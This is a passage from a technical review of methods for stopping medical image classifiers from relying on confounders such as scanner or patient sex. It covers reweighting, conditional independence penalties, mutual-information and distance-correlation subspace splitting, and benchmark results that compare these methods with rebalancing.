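In the third experiment, CF-Net predicted bone age from 12,611 hand X-rays of children, with sex as the confounder. The boys were 16 months older on average. Because age is continuous, no group of children shares a single age, so the team took children between 75 and 175 months old and resampled them into 10,000 boys and 10,000 girls with matching ages. This amounts to rebalancing the data for the confounder head alone. The mean error fell from 13.8 months with ordinary training to 11.2 with CF-Net, and the gap between the sexes narrowed. Without the age matching,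 CF-Net did about as well as the ordinary network.

### Which independence the causal structure calls for

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out when each kind of independence is appropriate. They start from a requirement on individual predictions. Let $X(c)$ be the image that a patient would have produced if the confounder had been $c$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

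$$f(X(c)) = f(X(c'))$$

for all values $c$ and $c'$. With a scanner as the confounder, this means that the same patient would get the same prediction from either machine. Researchers rarely have both scans, so they cannot check this directly. But an invariant predictor must also satisfy an independence condition that they can check in ordinary data, and which one depends on how the data arose.

| Direction of cause | Source of the link between confounder and label | Condition |
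|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Common cause or selection | Conditional independence |
| Input causes label | Common cause only | Marginal independence |
| Input causes label | Selection only, and the link is purely spurious | Conditional independence |

Diagnosis from images usually belongs in the first row, because the disease causes the signs in the image. Disease signs are then correlated with the scanner only because both are correlated with the diagnosis. That correlation disappears among patients with the same diagnosis, so a model that uses only disease signs meets the conditional requirement but not the marginal one. This is less clear if the label records a radiologist's reading of the image, because the image then influences the label.

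Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on text. They penalised the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions, between texts with different values of the confounder. They applied the penalty either across all texts (marginal) or separately within each label (conditional). In one test, where the label caused the text, they encoded an artificial confounder in the words "the" and "a" and then switched it. As few as 1.4% of predictions changed with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% with the best marginal penalty. On real product reviews of the same causal type, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to irrelevant changes than no penalty.

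Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, show why conditional independence protects a model when the correlation between scanner and diagnosis changes. The average loss on any test set is a weighted average of the losses on four groups, one for each combination of diagnosis and scanner. If the predictions are independent of the scanner given the diagnosis, the two diseased groups have the same loss, and so do the two healthy groups. Changing the mix of scanners within each diagnosis then leaves the average loss unchanged, so the model does equally well on the balanced and the inverted test set.

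The result holds only if the confounder does not change how the disease looks. Makar and D'Amour give electrocardiograms as a counterexample, since heart conditions look very different in children and adults. Learning such a predictor also requires training examples of every combination of confounder and diagnosis that will occur later. Worst-case confounding, as in the COVID-19 datasets, therefore remains unsolved. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for CF-Net.

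### Reweighting the data first

Conditional penalties are hard to estimate. In Makar and D'Amour's chest X-ray experiment, 30% of the training patients had pneumonia, and only 10% of those were men. A batch of 64 images therefore contained about two men with pneumonia, too few to compare with the women.

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, avoid splitting the batch by diagnosis. They give each image the weight

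$$u(y,c)=\frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)},$$

which removes the correlation between confounder and diagnosis. In the scanner example, each of the 950 common images gets a weight of 0.53 and each of the 50 rare ones a weight of 10. In the weighted data the disease is equally common on both scanners, so marginal independence no longer conflicts with accuracy. The method then applies a marginal MMD penalty to the weighted features, along with the weighted diagnostic loss.

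Makar and colleagues also address how to choose the penalty strength when the validation data are confounded. They first discard every setting for which the weighted MMD on the validation images differs significantly from zero, then choose the best-performing setting from those that remain.

They tested the method on pneumonia in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. They first undersampled healthy women so that sex and diagnosis agreed in 90% of the training images. The table gives the AUROC.

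| Method | Same correlation as in training | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71% | 62% |
| Weighting alone | 86% | 69% |
| Marginal penalty, no weighting | 75% | 70% |
| Conditional penalty | 73% | 71% |
| Weighting and marginal penalty | 85% | 75% |

Combining weighting with the penalty did best on the balanced test set, and weighting alone accounted for about half of the gain over ordinary training. But the ordinary baseline looks suspiciously weak. It should do best on data like the training set, but it scored 15 points below the weighted version there, and its standard error over five runs was 6 points. The combination's 6-point advantage over weighting alone is better evidence that the penalty helps.

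### Objections to conditional independence

Conditional independence does not guarantee that individual predictions ignore the confounder. Suppose that, regardless of diagnosis, moving from scanner A to scanner B would change half of all predictions from positive to negative and the other half from negative to positive. Both scanners would have the same rate of positive predictions, yet every patient's result would depend on the scanner. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that, for yes-or-no predictions, no set of independence conditions limits how many would change if the confounder did. A model that passes an independence test may therefore still fail if someone alters the confounder in the image.

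Petersen and colleagues object that a single diagnosis can cover very different patients. If one hospital receives more advanced cases, its diseased patients should look different from those at another hospital. Conditional independence forces the encoder to give both groups the same distribution of features, so it can represent a severe case at one hospital like a mild case at the other. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (September 2026) raises the same problem of variation within a diagnosis.

 
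The same paper also derives the limit on accuracy that marginal independence imposes when disease rates differ.

Another drawback is that the predicted probabilities cannot be right for both groups. In the scanner example, suppose the model detects a disease sign that is correct 80% of the time on either scanner. Given the disease rates in the training data, a patient with this sign has a 99% chance of disease if the image comes from scanner A, but only a 17% chance if it comes from scanner B. A model that ignores the scanner must give both patients the same probability. If the difference in disease rates is real, for example because scanner A is in an emergency department, the model discards useful information.

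### When removal can help at all

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, argue that removing a confounder cannot improve diagnosis when the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. If the confounder helps to predict the label in training, it also helps on such a test set, so removing it discards useful information. If it does not help, ordinary training does not push the model to use it.

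Their proof assumes that features independent of the confounder depend only on signs of the disease. The classifier that uses the scanner against the correlation is a counterexample. But the conclusion follows without that assumption when disease rates differ between the groups and the image reveals the confounder. Features with the same distribution in both groups give both groups the same average predicted risk, while the best predictions from the full image have a different average in each group.

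Jones and colleagues allow an exception when a model has too little training data, because the constraint may then help it learn more efficiently. A similar effect could explain why CF-Net reduced the error in bone age on a random split of the same dataset.

They used five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, with age, sex, race or skin type as the confounder. They added one of three biases to the training data for one group of patients: they removed half of the diseased patients, labelled half of them healthy, or blurred half of their images. They then compared adversarial and ordinary training on unbiased test sets. The study comprised 660 training runs, including those without added bias.

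Adversarial training improved accuracy for the affected group only when the bias was blurring and the confounder was easy to recognise in the images. It helped little with the other biases, and it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups when the confounder was hard to recognise. Repeating the experiments with a class-conditional method from *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) produced the same trends.

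The conditional result is discouraging because removing diseased patients from one group creates exactly the kind of correlation for which conditional independence is recommended in theory. However, the bias was mild. If half of each group had been diseased at first, removing half of the cases from one group would have lowered its disease rate only to a third. The shortcut available in ordinary training is then much weaker than in Makar and colleagues' data, where sex and diagnosis agreed in 90% of images.

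Removal works better when a network can easily recognise the confounder. Jones and colleagues suggest that a confounder that is hard to extract may share features with the disease, so removing one damages the other. Removal may therefore work well for hospitals and scanners, since networks can identify the hospital from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, but the study tested only patient characteristics.

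## Splitting the representation into a disease part and a confounder part

Subspace splitting aims to confine the confounder to its own part of the representation, called a subspace, and keep it out of the part used to predict disease. Adversarial training aims to remove the confounder from the representation entirely. Both methods require developers to know the confounder in advance and have labels for it.

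### Architecture and loss

The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers $h$, which the developers split into a disease subspace $h_y$ and a confounder subspace $h_c$. In the benchmark by Müller and Berens, $h$ has four numbers, two in each subspace. The disease head predicts the diagnosis from $h_y$ alone, and the confounder head predicts the confounder, such as the scanner, from $h_c$ alone. Training uses no gradient reversal, so it makes $h_c$ more informative about the scanner. The finished model needs only $h_y$ and the disease head to make a diagnosis.

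Cutting the list does not separate the information. If scanner and diagnosis agree in 95% of the training images, scanner information in $h_y$ lowers the disease loss, and a second copy of it in $h_c$ does nothing to prevent this. The total loss therefore includes a penalty $D$ on statistical dependence between the subspaces:

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}_y(h_y)+\mathcal{L}_c(h_c)\big)+\lambda\,D(h_y,h_c)$$

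$\mathcal{L}_y$ and $\mathcal{L}_c$ are the prediction losses for the diagnosis and the confounder, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $h_c$ determines the scanner and $h_y$ is independent of $h_c$, then $h_y$ contains no information about the scanner. Both conditions are necessary. For example, an $h_c$ that is the same for every image is independent of any $h_y$, even one that contains only scanner information.

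### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It compares how often pairs of values actually occur together with how often they would if the two quantities were independent:

$$I(h_y;h_c)=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(h_y,h_c)\,\|\,P(h_y)\,P(h_c)\big)$$

It is zero only under independence. Computing it exactly requires the probability distributions, which nobody knows for the features of a neural network. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, therefore trained a second network to estimate it. Their estimator, MINE, uses a network $T$ that takes a pair $(h_y,h_c)$ and returns a score. Real pairs come from the same image. Shuffling the confounder halves among the images of a batch produces pairs with no dependence. For any $T$,

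$$I(h_y;h_c)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T}\big],$$

so training $T$ to make the right-hand side as large as possible brings it close to the true value. The best $T$ gives high scores to pairs that occur more often in reality than after shuffling. In tests on normally distributed data with known mutual information, MINE was almost exact for pairs of single numbers. For pairs of 20-dimensional vectors it was clearly better than an older method based on nearest neighbours.

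Using MINE as a penalty makes training another minimax game, because the encoder is trained to lower the estimate and $T$ is trained to raise it. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* trains the encoder on one batch and then $T$ on several, which slows training. Like the adversarial confounder head, $T$ gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, so the encoder can lower the estimate by producing dependence that $T$ fails to detect.

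In practice the estimate may not be a lower bound. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation for Channel Coding* (2020) points out that the logarithm of an average over a finite sample is biased, so the estimate can be above or below the true value. Belghazi and colleagues use a moving average over batches to reduce the gradient error this bias causes. *CCMI* (2019) adds that the estimate is very sensitive to the size of $T$, the batch size and the learning rate.

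### Distance correlation

Distance correlation needs no second network. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced it as a general test of dependence. The correlation is high when images that lie close together in one subspace also lie close together in the other.

The calculation starts with the distance $a_{ij}$ between images $i$ and $j$ in the disease subspace, for every pair in a batch of $n$ images. Subtracting the mean of row $i$ and the mean of column $j$, then adding the overall mean, gives the centred distance $A_{ij}$. The same steps in the confounder subspace give $B_{ij}$. The distance covariance and distance correlation are

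$$\mathrm{dCov}(h_y,h_c)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}},\qquad \mathrm{dCor}(h_y,h_c)=\frac{\mathrm{dCov}(h_y,h_c)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dCov}(h_y,h_y)\,\mathrm{dCov}(h_c,h_c)}}.$$

Distance correlation lies between 0 and 1, and over the full distribution it is zero only when the two quantities are independent. Ordinary correlation can be zero even for strongly dependent quantities, such as a variable distributed symmetrically around zero and its square. A distance correlation computed from a batch is never negative, so chance alone makes it positive on average. Small batches therefore produce some penalty even when the subspaces are independent.

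### Maximum mean discrepancy

For samples $p$ from a distribution $P$ and $q$ from a distribution $Q$, the squared distance between the distributions is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(p,p')]+\mathbb{E}[k(q,q')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)],$$

where $p'$ and $q'$ are further independent samples and the kernel $k$ measures similarity. A Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the usual way to estimate MMD from samples. With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero if and only if the two distributions are the same, as *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection* (2026) notes.

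Veitch et al. and Makar et al. used MMD to compare the features of groups with different values of the confounder, which does test for dependence on the confounder. Müller and Berens instead use it to compare the two subspaces, $h_y$ and $h_c$. This encourages the subspaces to have the same distribution, but not to be independent, as they describe it. If $h_y$ and $h_c$ are identical for every image, they are fully dependent, yet the penalty is zero apart from a term inversely proportional to the batch size. Two independent subspaces with different averages get a positive penalty. Shuffling $h_c$ among images would remove all dependence between the subspaces but barely change the penalty.

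A correct version would apply MMD to real and shuffled pairs, the two sets that MINE compares. Statisticians call this measure the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) shows that this criterion is equivalent to distance covariance when its kernel is built from distances, so the corrected MMD penalty would be very close to distance correlation.

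### The penalty on a correct solution

Suppose the encoder has found the ideal solution for the scanner example. The disease subspace holds a single number, 1 for diseased and 0 for healthy, and the confounder subspace holds 1 for scanner A and 0 for scanner B. Both numbers are correct for every image. As before, the two labels match in 95% of the training images.

For distance correlation, each centred distance is $-\tfrac12$ if two images have the same value and $+\tfrac12$ if they differ. The average product of the centred distances is $(0.95-0.05)^2/4$ between the two subspaces and $1/4$ between each subspace and itself. The squared distance correlation is the ratio of these averages, 0.81, so the distance correlation is 0.9.

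Matching pairs make up 95% of the real pairs and 50% of the shuffled ones, so their best score is $\ln(0.95/0.5)\approx0.64$. The best score for the other pairs is $\ln(0.05/0.5)\approx-2.30$. The average score over the real pairs is $0.95\times0.64-0.05\times2.30\approx0.49$, and the second term of the bound is zero, so the mutual information is about 0.49 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.71 bits.

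The table compares this ideal encoder with one that stores the scanner in both subspaces, before and after rebalancing.

| Disease subspace holds | Training data | Distance correlation | Mutual information | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 95% agreement | 0.9 | 0.71 bits | 0 |
| Scanner | 95% agreement | 1 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Diagnosis | Rebalanced | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Scanner | Rebalanced | 1 | 1 bit | 0 |

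Without rebalancing, the correct solution incurs nearly the same distance-correlation penalty as the complete shortcut. Mutual information distinguishes between them better. After rebalancing, both measures penalise only the shortcut. MMD is zero in every row.

A strong penalty on the confounded data can push training away from the correct solution. The ideal encoder has no prediction loss, but its penalty is $0.49\lambda$, with mutual information in nats. An encoder that empties the confounder subspace has no penalty, and its total loss is half of $\ln2$, or 0.35, because the confounder head performs at chance. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.7, emptying the subspace gives the lower loss. Emptying the disease subspace instead would give the same loss. In real images the disease is usually harder to recognise than the scanner, so emptying the disease subspace adds less to the loss.

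Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) proved in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that this conflict is unavoidable when two labels are correlated, because independent subspaces cannot both determine their labels completely. In the example, a subspace that fully determined the diagnosis and another that fully determined the scanner would share at least the 0.71 bits of information that the two labels share.

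### The conditional remedy

Funke and colleagues require conditional independence instead, given each label in turn:

$$I(h_y;h_c\mid y)=0\quad\text{and}\quad I(h_y;h_c\mid c)=0$$

The ideal encoder now has zero penalty, because its disease subspace has the same value for every diseased patient and so carries no information about the scanner within that group. An encoder that encodes the scanner in both subspaces still has a penalty of 0.29 bits under the first condition.

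A linear model illustrates the difference. It estimates two factors, $s_1$ and $s_2$, from one noisy measurement of each, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The factors have a correlation of 0.8 in training. The table gives the share of the factors' variance that the model explains.

| Training | Correlation 0.8 | No correlation | Estimate of $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.9% | 87.6% | $0.81x_1+0.14x_2$ |
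| Independent subspaces | 69.8% | 65.0% | $1.07x_1-0.46x_2$ |
| Conditionally independent subspaces | 90.9% | 90.9% | $x_1$ |

Without a penalty, the model uses the second measurement to compensate for noise in the first, a mild form of shortcut reliance. Forcing the subspaces to be independent makes the model subtract the second measurement instead. It then does worse even when the factors are uncorrelated, because it still uses the wrong measurement. Of the three approaches, only the conditional penalty recovers the right rule.

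For images, Funke and colleagues enforce the condition by shuffling. Within a batch, they shuffle the confounder halves only among images that share a label value, such as the same diagnosis. A discriminator network learns to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. They repeat this for every value of every label.

They tested the method on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with sex and smiling as the two labels. In the training data, most men smiled and most women did not, with a correlation of 0.8. Without a penalty, the model made errors on 4–5% of the common combinations, but on 33% of smiling women and 49% of unsmiling men. The conditional penalty lowered these two rates to 19% and 25%, while errors on the common combinations rose to 9%. With the unconditional penalty, the model made more errors on the common combinations,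 24% for unsmiling women and 28% for smiling men, than on smiling women, at 11%. This is roughly what one would expect if the model used one label to offset the other, as in the linear example.

The conditional penalty thus reduced reliance on the correlation without eliminating it. The experiment also only loosely resembled medical image classification, since the encoder was a small network without convolutions and the photographs were only 64 pixels wide.

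Shuffling works only for labels with discrete values, so a confounder such as age has to be divided into groups. It also takes more computation as the number of labels and values grows. As with other conditional penalties, each batch contains few images of rare combinations of disease and confounder, and under perfect confounding there are none. If every diseased patient comes from the same scanner and no healthy patient does, for example, the conditional penalty is zero even when the classifier relies entirely on the scanner.

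One advantage is that not every image needs both labels. After Funke and colleagues removed some of the labels from CelebA, the conditional method still did better than the other two when the correlations changed.

### MIMM and MIMM-X

In medical imaging, most of the work on splitting with MINE comes from a group in Tübingen and Stuttgart. *Avoiding shortcut-learning by mutual information minimization in deep learning-based MR image processing* (Fay, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to recognise sex from 8,326 brain MRIs from two population studies, the UK Biobank and the German National Cohort (NAKO). In the training data, 90% of the women came from the UK Biobank and 90% of the men from NAKO. On a test set with this pattern inverted, accuracy fell by 15% without the mutual-information penalty and by less than 0.1% with it. A fuller version by Fay, Cobos and colleagues (2023)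 named the method MIMM, for Mutual Information Minimization Model, and tested it on five databases.

*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extends MIMM from one confounder to several. It divides the encoder's output into $N+1$ equal blocks, one for the main task and one for each of $N$ confounders. A single MINE network estimates the mutual information between the task block and all the confounder blocks together, so each confounder does not need its own estimator. The penalty does not separate the confounder blocks from each other, and the main task does not require it to.

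With several prediction losses, the easy ones can dominate training. MIMM-X therefore gives each loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ a weight that depends on how it compares with the average loss $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=0}^{N}\gamma_i\mathcal{L}_i+\lambda\,\mathrm{MINE}(h_y,h_c),\qquad \gamma_i=\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_i}{\bar{\mathcal{L}}}\right)^{\alpha_i}$$

Index 0 denotes the main task, and $h_c$ contains all the confounder blocks. In the brain experiment below, the exponent $\alpha$ is 0.8 for the confounders. For the main task, it starts at 0.3 and rises very slightly during training. If the main loss is 0.6 and two confounder losses are 0.1 and 0.05, the weights are about 1.3, 0.5 and 0.3, so training concentrates on the main task.

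MIMM-X also learns an attention weight for each confounder. These weights add up to 1 and multiply the confounder blocks before the blocks enter the confounder head. The weights are the same for every image, and the linear head could undo the scaling, so they probably matter mainly by changing how the model trains.

### Results on brain MRI

In the first experiment, the network had to predict from one slice of a brain MRI whether a person was younger than 51 or older than 57. Sex and source study were the confounders, each with a confounding strength of 90%. The training set had 2,896 images. The table gives accuracy for age group, and "attention" means the learned weights on the confounder blocks.

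| Method | Same correlation as in training | Inverted | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 96.3% | 27.2% | 70.2% |
| Rebalancing | 91.8% | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| Distance correlation | 96.2% | 41.7% | 73.4% |
| MIMM | 74.4% | 45.7% | 58.9% |
| MIMM-X without scaling or attention | 46.3% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| MIMM-X with attention only | 94.2% | 33.2% | 69.0% |
| MIMM-X with loss scaling only | 85.6% | 74.2% | 79.8% |
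| Full MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.8% | 82.6% |

The full method clearly prevented most of the shortcut reliance that appeared without a penalty. Fay and colleagues conclude that it generalised best, because it had the highest accuracy on the inverted set and the smallest drop from the data with the training correlation. But it beat rebalancing on the inverted set by only 0.9 percentage points, or about five of 538 images. Rebalancing led by 4.7 points on the balanced set, or about 83 of 1,760 images, so the results favour rebalancing, if anything. MIMM-X's drop was smaller partly because its accuracy started lower.

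The penalty can fail when parts of the method are removed. Without loss scaling or attention, accuracy on the main task, predicting age, was close to chance on all three sets, while the confounder blocks still identified sex in 72–89% of cases and the source study in 96–99%. Training had apparently reduced the penalty by making the encoder worse at the main task.

With attention but no loss scaling, the opposite happened. The confounder blocks identified sex in only 58–67% of cases and the source study in 45–57%. The task block could then use both confounders with little penalty, and accuracy on the inverted set fell to 33.2%. These two results match the two ways of emptying a subspace described in the scanner example. A penalty that compares the task block with the confounder's label, like Makar and colleagues', avoids the second failure because the encoder cannot change the label.

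The comparison with distance correlation is not quite fair, because Fay and colleagues tested distance correlation without loss scaling or attention, while the rebalanced network had both. Without these additions, MIMM-X did 20 points worse than distance correlation on the balanced set, so the full method's advantage may come from the loss scaling and not from MINE.

Fay and colleagues also argue that rebalancing adds a lot of computation, because repeating images from rare combinations more than tripled the size of the training set. But MIMM-X also adds computation, since it used five of every six batches in this experiment to train the MINE network.

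### Results on chest X-rays

The second experiment used CheXpert X-rays, with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as the diagnosis and sex and age as the confounders. Without a penalty, accuracy was 42.6% on the inverted set and 64.0% on the balanced set. Rebalancing reached 70.3% and 76.4%, while MIMM-X reached 70.4% and 76.5%, so the two methods were practically equal.

On images with the training correlation, MIMM-X scored 86.3% and rebalancing 77.7%. MIMM-X therefore dropped 16 points on the inverted set, and rebalancing dropped 7. Fay and colleagues judge success by the absence of such a drop, and by that criterion MIMM-X still relied on the confounders more than rebalancing did.

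In a third experiment, meant to be more realistic, the team made only sex strongly correlated with pleural effusion and left age and the presence of other lung diseases as they naturally occurred. MIMM-X scored 70.2% on the inverted set, compared with 69.4% for rebalancing and 57.4% without a penalty. On the balanced set, all three scored between 71.4% and 72.9%.

The block for other lung diseases predicted its own label with only about 58% accuracy, so the penalty could do little to keep information about those diseases out of the disease block. It is also doubtful that the penalty should exclude this information, since some of those diseases may be medically related to the effusion and could be legitimate evidence for it.

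None of the three experiments combined the MINE penalty with rebalancing, although on rebalanced data the correct solution would no longer incur a penalty.

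## How the disentanglement methods compare with each other and with rebalancing

Rebalancing changes only the mix of training images, for example by repeating some of them, so it is a natural baseline for disentanglement. If it works as well as an extra penalty or a second classifier, developers have little reason to add either. Müller and Berens ran the broadest comparison in February 2026, testing adversarial training and three kinds of subspace splitting, each with and without rebalancing.

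### Rebalancing

Developers usually rebalance by oversampling, which repeats images of the rare combinations of diagnosis and confounder until all combinations are equally common. In the scanner example, each common combination has 475 images and each rare one has 25. Using every rare image 19 times gives 475 images of each combination, or 1,900 in total. Scanner and diagnosis now agree in half of the images, so the scanner's log-odds are zero and the best model uses only the disease signs.

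Giving each rare image 19 times the weight of a common one has the same effect on the average loss. Developers could also discard common images until each combination has the same number of images, but only 100 of the 1,000 images would remain.

Even with repetition, the model still trains on only 25 diseased patients from scanner B, and a large network can memorise them. The loss on their images then falls even if the network still relies on the scanner for everyone else.

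The problem grows with the number of confounders, because two binary confounders and a diagnosis already make eight combinations. In the brain MRI experiment by Fay and colleagues, rebalancing more than tripled the size of the training set. That growth would be expected if each confounder matched the age group in 90% of images, independently of the other. The most common combination would then make up 81% of an age group and the rarest 1%, so training would use about 14 images per age group 81 times each. Under worst-case confounding, some combinations have no images, so rebalancing is impossible.

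Rebalancing also requires a confounder label for each training image, but developers can sometimes estimate these labels from a few labelled examples. Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, labelled 20 images for each value of the confounder and averaged each group's features from a pretrained network. They then gave every other image the label of the nearest average. The AUROC of these estimates was 97% for medical devices in chest X-rays and 81% for rulers in photographs of skin lesions.

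If the disease really is more common in one group, rebalancing removes useful information. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the damage in simulated patient records without images. In one setting, a fifth of the patients belonged to a group with a disease rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. Reweighting increased the share of cases missed in this group by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so developers who checked only accuracy would not have noticed.

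### The benchmark and its results

Müller and Berens used three datasets. In the first, the network had to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the confounder was whether the strokes were thin or thick. In the second, it had to detect pleural effusion on CheXpert X-rays, and the confounder was the patient's sex. The third contained cross-sectional scans of the retina, some of which showed drusen, small deposits under the retina. Its confounder was artificial, a filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail to imitate noise from the imaging device.

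In each training set, confounding strength was 95% and half of the images were positive. The team compared ten training schemes: ordinary training, rebalancing, and each of the four disentanglement methods with and without rebalancing. They ran each scheme five times, holding out a different fifth of the training data for validation each time, and tested the models on the original, balanced and inverted test sets. The table gives the AUROC on the inverted sets, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

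| Training | Digits | Pleural effusion | Drusen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88 ± 3% | 46 ± 4% | 74 ± 15% |
| Rebalancing | 97 ± 0% | 84 ± 5% | 90 ± 9% |
| Adversarial | 96 ± 1% | 64 ± 4% | 93 ± 5% |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 96 ± 1% | 72 ± 9% | 92 ± 4% |
| Distance correlation | 92 ± 1% | 49 ± 9% | 88 ± 5% |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 98 ± 0% | 85 ± 4% | 98 ± 0% |
| Mutual information (MINE) | 98 ± 1% | 85 ± 3% | 97 ± 1% |
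| MINE, rebalanced | 97 ± 1% | 84 ± 3% | 97 ± 2% |
| MMD | 91 ± 1% | 49 ± 4% | 82 ± 3% |
| MMD, rebalanced | 97 ± 1% | 77 ± 3% | 93 ± 4% |

The methods differed most on pleural effusion. Ordinary training did slightly worse than guessing, and distance correlation and MMD alone barely improved on it. Rebalancing alone added 38 points and raised AUROC from 79% to 88% on both the original and the balanced test set. On the original drusen images, none of which had the filter, every scheme scored 98% or 99%.

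Adding rebalancing improved distance correlation by 36 points on pleural effusion. This fits the arithmetic in the previous section, where the penalty was nearly the same for a correct solution and one that relied entirely on the shortcut until the data were rebalanced. Adversarial training gained less and varied more between runs. MMD also improved but remained below rebalancing alone. Its gain probably came from rebalancing, since this version of the MMD penalty does not measure dependence.

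### Whether the combination beats rebalancing alone

Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine rebalancing with disentanglement and are more robust than those using rebalancing alone. Their AUROC results support this only in part. On pleural effusion, distance correlation with rebalancing scored one point higher than rebalancing alone, with standard deviations of 4 and 5 points. The other three combinations did no better than rebalancing alone, and the one with adversarial training scored 12 points lower. On digits, the best combination also scored one point higher than rebalancing alone.

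The case is stronger on drusen, where all four combinations beat rebalancing alone. Distance correlation with rebalancing reached 98% with almost no variation, compared with 90 ± 9% for rebalancing alone. But the filter is artificial, and these results come from one dataset with 500 original test images from 225 patients.

The methods differ more clearly in the probe results. Müller and Berens predicted the confounder for each test image from the 30 images with the most similar disease subspace. Unlike the linear probes in earlier studies, this probe can also find nonlinear patterns. The table gives its accuracy on the balanced test sets, where guessing gives 50%. For adversarial training, which has no subspaces, the probe used the whole representation.

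| Training | Stroke thickness | Sex | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| MINE | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| MINE, rebalanced | 52% | 50% | 54% |
| MMD | 72% | 82% | 88% |
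| MMD, rebalanced | 98% | 60% | 96% |

Rebalancing left a lot of confounder information in the disease subspace. On digits, the probe predicted stroke thickness better after rebalancing than after ordinary training. But AUROC on the inverted set rose from 88% to 97%, so the network had mostly stopped using thickness to classify the digits.

The disease subspace has two numbers, and the two-class linear head classifies using one weighted sum of them. Information that does not change this sum does not affect the prediction. Rebalancing therefore only needs to remove the confounder from the sum, whereas a dependence penalty acts on both numbers. With distance correlation and rebalancing, the points in the disease subspace fell almost on a line, which left little room for other information.

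The cleaner subspace matters if developers plan to train a new final layer on the same features, since that layer could learn to use any remaining confounder information. If they keep the existing final layer, AUROC on the inverted set is more relevant.

### Why MINE works without rebalancing

MINE did about as well without rebalancing as with it, which is surprising, given the conflict between independent subspaces and correlated labels.

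Part of the answer may be that real disease signs are weak. On balanced pleural effusion images, the probe correctly predicted disease from MINE's disease subspace in 80% of cases and sex from the confounder subspace in 90%. If these errors are independent, the two predictions agree in about 72% of the training images. Treated as yes-or-no variables, they then share only 0.14 bits of information, compared with 0.71 bits in the ideal case and 1 bit if the disease subspace just copied the predicted sex.

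Mutual information therefore penalises the shortcut about seven times as heavily as the correct solution, while distance correlation penalises it little more than twice as heavily (1 against 0.43). A penalty strong enough to remove the shortcut would then do less damage to the correct solution with MINE than with distance correlation. This is only a rough guide, because the subspaces hold continuous numbers and MINE only estimates their mutual information.

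In *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, an earlier benchmark by the same group and colleagues, MINE lowered the AUROC for pleural effusion from 98.5% to 93.8% on validation images with the training correlation, while distance correlation lowered it only to 98.3%. A model that stops using the shortcut has to do worse on such images, so distance correlation had evidently changed little. A larger $\lambda$ might have helped, or it might have damaged the disease features as well.

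That 2024 study used only two datasets, digits and chest X-rays, and tested neither MMD nor any combination with rebalancing. On the inverted pleural effusion set, MINE reached 87.7% and rebalancing 79.8%, a lead of about 8 points that shrank to one point in the 2026 results. The chest X-ray network had changed from a ResNet50 to the smaller ResNet18 by then, along with other training settings, so it is hard to tell which result is more typical.

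MINE's success also depends on the details of training, as MIMM-X's failure without loss scaling showed.

### Confounding strength

Müller and Berens also varied the confounding strength in training from about 70% to 98%, keeping the same inverted test set. On digits, no method improved much over ordinary training up to 85%. Gains were about 5–10 points at 95%, and reached 25–30 points for the best methods at 98%. On drusen, improvements appeared at around 90–93% and reached 40–50 points at 98%. On pleural effusion, several methods already helped at 70–85%, but adversarial training without rebalancing got worse above 90%. This would be expected if removing the confounder conflicts more with predicting the diagnosis as the two become more correlated.

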